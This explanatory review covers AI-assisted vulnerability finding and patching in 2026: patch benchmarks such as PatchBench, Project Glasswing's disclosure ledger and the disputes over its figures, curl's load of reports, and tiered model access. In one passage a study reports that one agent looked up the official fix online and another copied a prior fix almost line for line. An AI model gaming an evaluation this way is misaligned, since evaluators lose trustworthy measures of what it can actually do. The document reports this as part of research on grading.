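Both sides had something to gain. FLAWED was the first project of 1Password's new security research team, and it used two patches from Patch the Planet, a program Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, as a case study in the limits of AI patching. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes in the first week, so the company's reply to FLAWED defended its own work and OpenAI's models. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes the paper for careless errors and for ignoring earlier research. It also says that all three FLAWED authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain used to work too.

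### Stricter tests of newer models

University researchers have tried to measure the correctness of patches more carefully. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The researchers had found that about a quarter of AI patches for an older set of flaws were extremely similar to the developers' own, which suggests that the models had memorized them. For the new test, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code.

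They also made the checks stricter. For each flaw, they generated variants of the PoV and required the patch to block them all. They then ran the patched program on harmless inputs and compared its output with that of a correctly patched copy. A patch also had to pass the project's own tests.

The table gives the results for seven of the systems. Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands are general coding tools, while Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from the Challenge, running on 2026 models.

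| System | Blocks supplied PoV | Blocks all PoV variants | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 57% |
| Atlantis | 92% | 71% | 48% |
| Buttercup | 72% | 58% | 43% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| RoboDuck | 47% | 40% | 30% |

Newer models repair flaws better. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands raised the share of correct patches from 42% to 58%. A test that only reran the supplied PoV would have missed almost all of this progress, because both models already scored above 95% on it. The best general tools also beat the Challenge's winners, including Atlantis, which could spend four times as much per task.

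Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks remained unsolved by any system, and raising the budget up to fivefold helped very little. However, Shen and colleagues chose flaws in which the program crashes far from the original mistake, so the best system would probably fix more than 59% of ordinary flaws. They also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, so part of Trail of Bits' objection to FLAWED applies here.

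A Northwestern University study checked patches for 112 real flaws differently, by running the tests that maintainers had written for their own fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. Such scores can be too high or too low. The researchers caught one agent looking up the official fix on the web and another copying an earlier, related fix almost line for line from the project's history. They also found a correct patch that failed only because two test files clashed. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points, which supports Trail of Bits' complaint about prompts that forbade testing.

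## Results from AI vulnerability programs in use

Unlike in an experiment, nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The largest public record of AI searching for them comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026.

### What Project Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

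The flaws Mythos Preview found include one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding flaws to its strong coding and reasoning. This counts against the 2022 judgment that cyberdefense has few capabilities externalities, because the improvement came from the underlying model.

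In a May update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-week project in which an older Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's result is the best evidence from the program that AI search can lead to fixes. It is also a favorable case, because Mozilla controls the code and browsers are among the easiest programs to update.

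In October, Anthropic announced that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had received a high or critical rating so far.

The partners' figure of 129,000 comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation is weak, because partners that found many flaws may have been more willing to report them. The figure counts verified flaws, and Anthropic did not say how many the partners fixed.

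### VulnCheck's count of the public ledger

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reached a much harsher verdict from public data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 37,966 findings by November 2, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked only 217 as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes since September.

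These figures match Anthropic's records, but VulnCheck misinterprets several of them. The 37,966 findings come from scans of open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has reviewed it. Dividing 217 by 37,966 therefore counts thousands of unconfirmed candidates as flaws that nobody fixed.

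The 7,349 are entries in a ledger, and Anthropic has published few useful details about most of them. A typical entry shows a status, severity ratings and a hash, a code computed from the report that lets Anthropic prove later what it had found. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only after the disclosure period ends. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, notes that 193 of the entries had not yet reached a maintainer.

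The number of fixes is also in dispute. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains alongside the ledger lists 629 patched flaws for the same date. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers released a fix, while only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The ledger may lag because details appear in it late. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, which supports the higher number because projects usually publish a CVE together with a fix.

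Repairs had not slowed to a near stop either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, so the total rose by 208 in about two months, not by 15.

Anthropic uses "duplicate" to mean a repeat of one of its own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates are not evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, though VulnCheck treats them as such. They do suggest that the headline total is too high, because they make up 23% of the ledger and the candidates that nobody has reviewed may repeat one another just as often. Garrity earlier counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of rediscovery.

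VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Totals that rely on Claude's ratings therefore probably overstate how many serious flaws it found.

Cornelißen also points out that the ledger omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The 217 therefore doesn't cover the whole program, and without a count of partners' fixes, the total is unknown. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had used another of its products, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code.

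### Where reports stall

The dashboard makes it possible to follow open-source findings from discovery to patch.

| Stage, November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before review | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 |
| Judged real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
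| Acknowledged by maintainers, from either route | 3,635 |
| Patched, from either route | 629 |

The hard part now comes after a model finds a candidate flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the academic test CyberGym at the start of 2025, and over 85% in 2026. The first delay comes at triage, where one of six outside firms reproduces each flaw, rates its severity and writes a report. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November.

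They judged 94.2% of those to be real, which Anthropic calls its true positive rate. This rate includes already reported flaws and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 83%.

About 4,100 of the findings that firms judged real do not appear among those reported after review. Some were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not reported many confirmed flaws because it and the firms lack capacity. An attacker with a similar model could find these flaws before they are reported.

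Maintainers respond to most reports (71%) but have patched only 12%. Recent reports lower that share, since maintainers normally have 90 days before publication, so older reports give a fairer test. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for flaws in that early group, about 60% of the group would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

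Some of those 1,596 reports did not need a patch, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 without review and some will have been wrong or duplicates. The patch count also misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. Still, the 90-day window, which Anthropic partly blamed in May, is too short to explain the delay. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported, so the average presumably covers only those 75.

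Installation is the least visible stage because the dashboard does not track it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that could make a fake bank website look genuine. The library's developers have patched it, but device makers still have to add the new version and deliver it to owners. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

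### The burden on maintainers

The download tool curl is an example of why reports wait. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained for years about invented AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that these had practically disappeared by October 2026. His team now had the harder problem of too many accurate reports. According to his newsletter of October 24, 2026, AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months, and at one point in October about ten arrived each day.

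Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl, which persuaded Stenberg to enroll the project in OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic opened that month. Enrolled projects receive reports without human review, which is faster but means maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

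On November 5, curl received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. VulnCheck cites an early result, in which curl had decided that 19 of the first 34 it published were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six and had yet to assess nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the outcome for all 45:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
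| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Most of the rejected reports therefore described real mistakes in the code that the curl team did not consider security problems. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low number of accepted reports. In the report that was completely wrong, the AI's suggested change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

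Forty-one reports still needed a fix. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the change. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open. Many AI reports to curl also involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The curl team can't ignore minor reports that describe real vulnerabilities, because another body can issue the CVE if the team refuses.

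An overload of good vulnerability reports has already changed how curl handles disclosure. Since October 26 the project has asked researchers to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Outside researchers already use AI to look for omissions in curl's fixes and for similar mistakes elsewhere, but they start too late, after the fixes are announced. Stenberg accepts that the new policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, which is what coordinated disclosure exists to prevent.

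Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. Poireault writes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard lists only 3,225, after Anthropic stopped counting the many that duplicated its other findings and some that it withdrew. Maintainers seem to have received well over a thousand reports that contained nothing new.

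### Sending fewer reports, or sending fixes

Other programs do more of the sorting and checking before they contact a maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. An average of about 17 reports per project is still substantial, but the maintainers did not have to sort through the thousands of raw findings.

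Cornelißen runs a much smaller program, KIberschutz, which checks every finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Glasswing, although both programs report about eight flaws per project on average. Cornelißen attributes the higher fix rate to the checking. The comparison favors his program because he chose the projects and the figures are his own, and because many of Anthropic's reports were recent, which gave maintainers less time to fix the flaws. Still, it suggests that maintainers can deal with well-prepared AI findings.

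Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, also proposes fixes for the bugs it reports. This saves maintainers time only if the fixes are correct, and the patching experiments give good reason to check each one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, partly for patching known flaws. The credits go where help is short, but they pay for AI use and not for the hours that maintainers spend reviewing the results.

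### Who can use the models

In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's partner list with three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing vulnerabilities and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing. Specialized Access, which existing Glasswing members received, has the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's Daybreak program similarly lets defenders use a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

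Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's help page on the program. This partly answers the objection that early access helps only large companies, but the access is limited. In a test of 50 tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Safety in the Red Team Access tier therefore depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic approves the right people.

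### Attacks and detection

Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in Rejetto's file server. VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence against the claim that AI has made hacking much more dangerous, but this evidence is weak because the number would be low too if flaws were fixed before attackers found them. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers discovered with their own AI tools, and their number matters most for the offense-defense balance.

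There is much less public evidence on detectors, which Hendrycks and Woodside preferred to tools that look for flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. Anthropic does not say how many transfers the model examined or how many false alarms it raised, so the case does not show how useful the alarms were overall. There seem to be no field measurements of AI intrusion detection comparable to the data on vulnerability reports.
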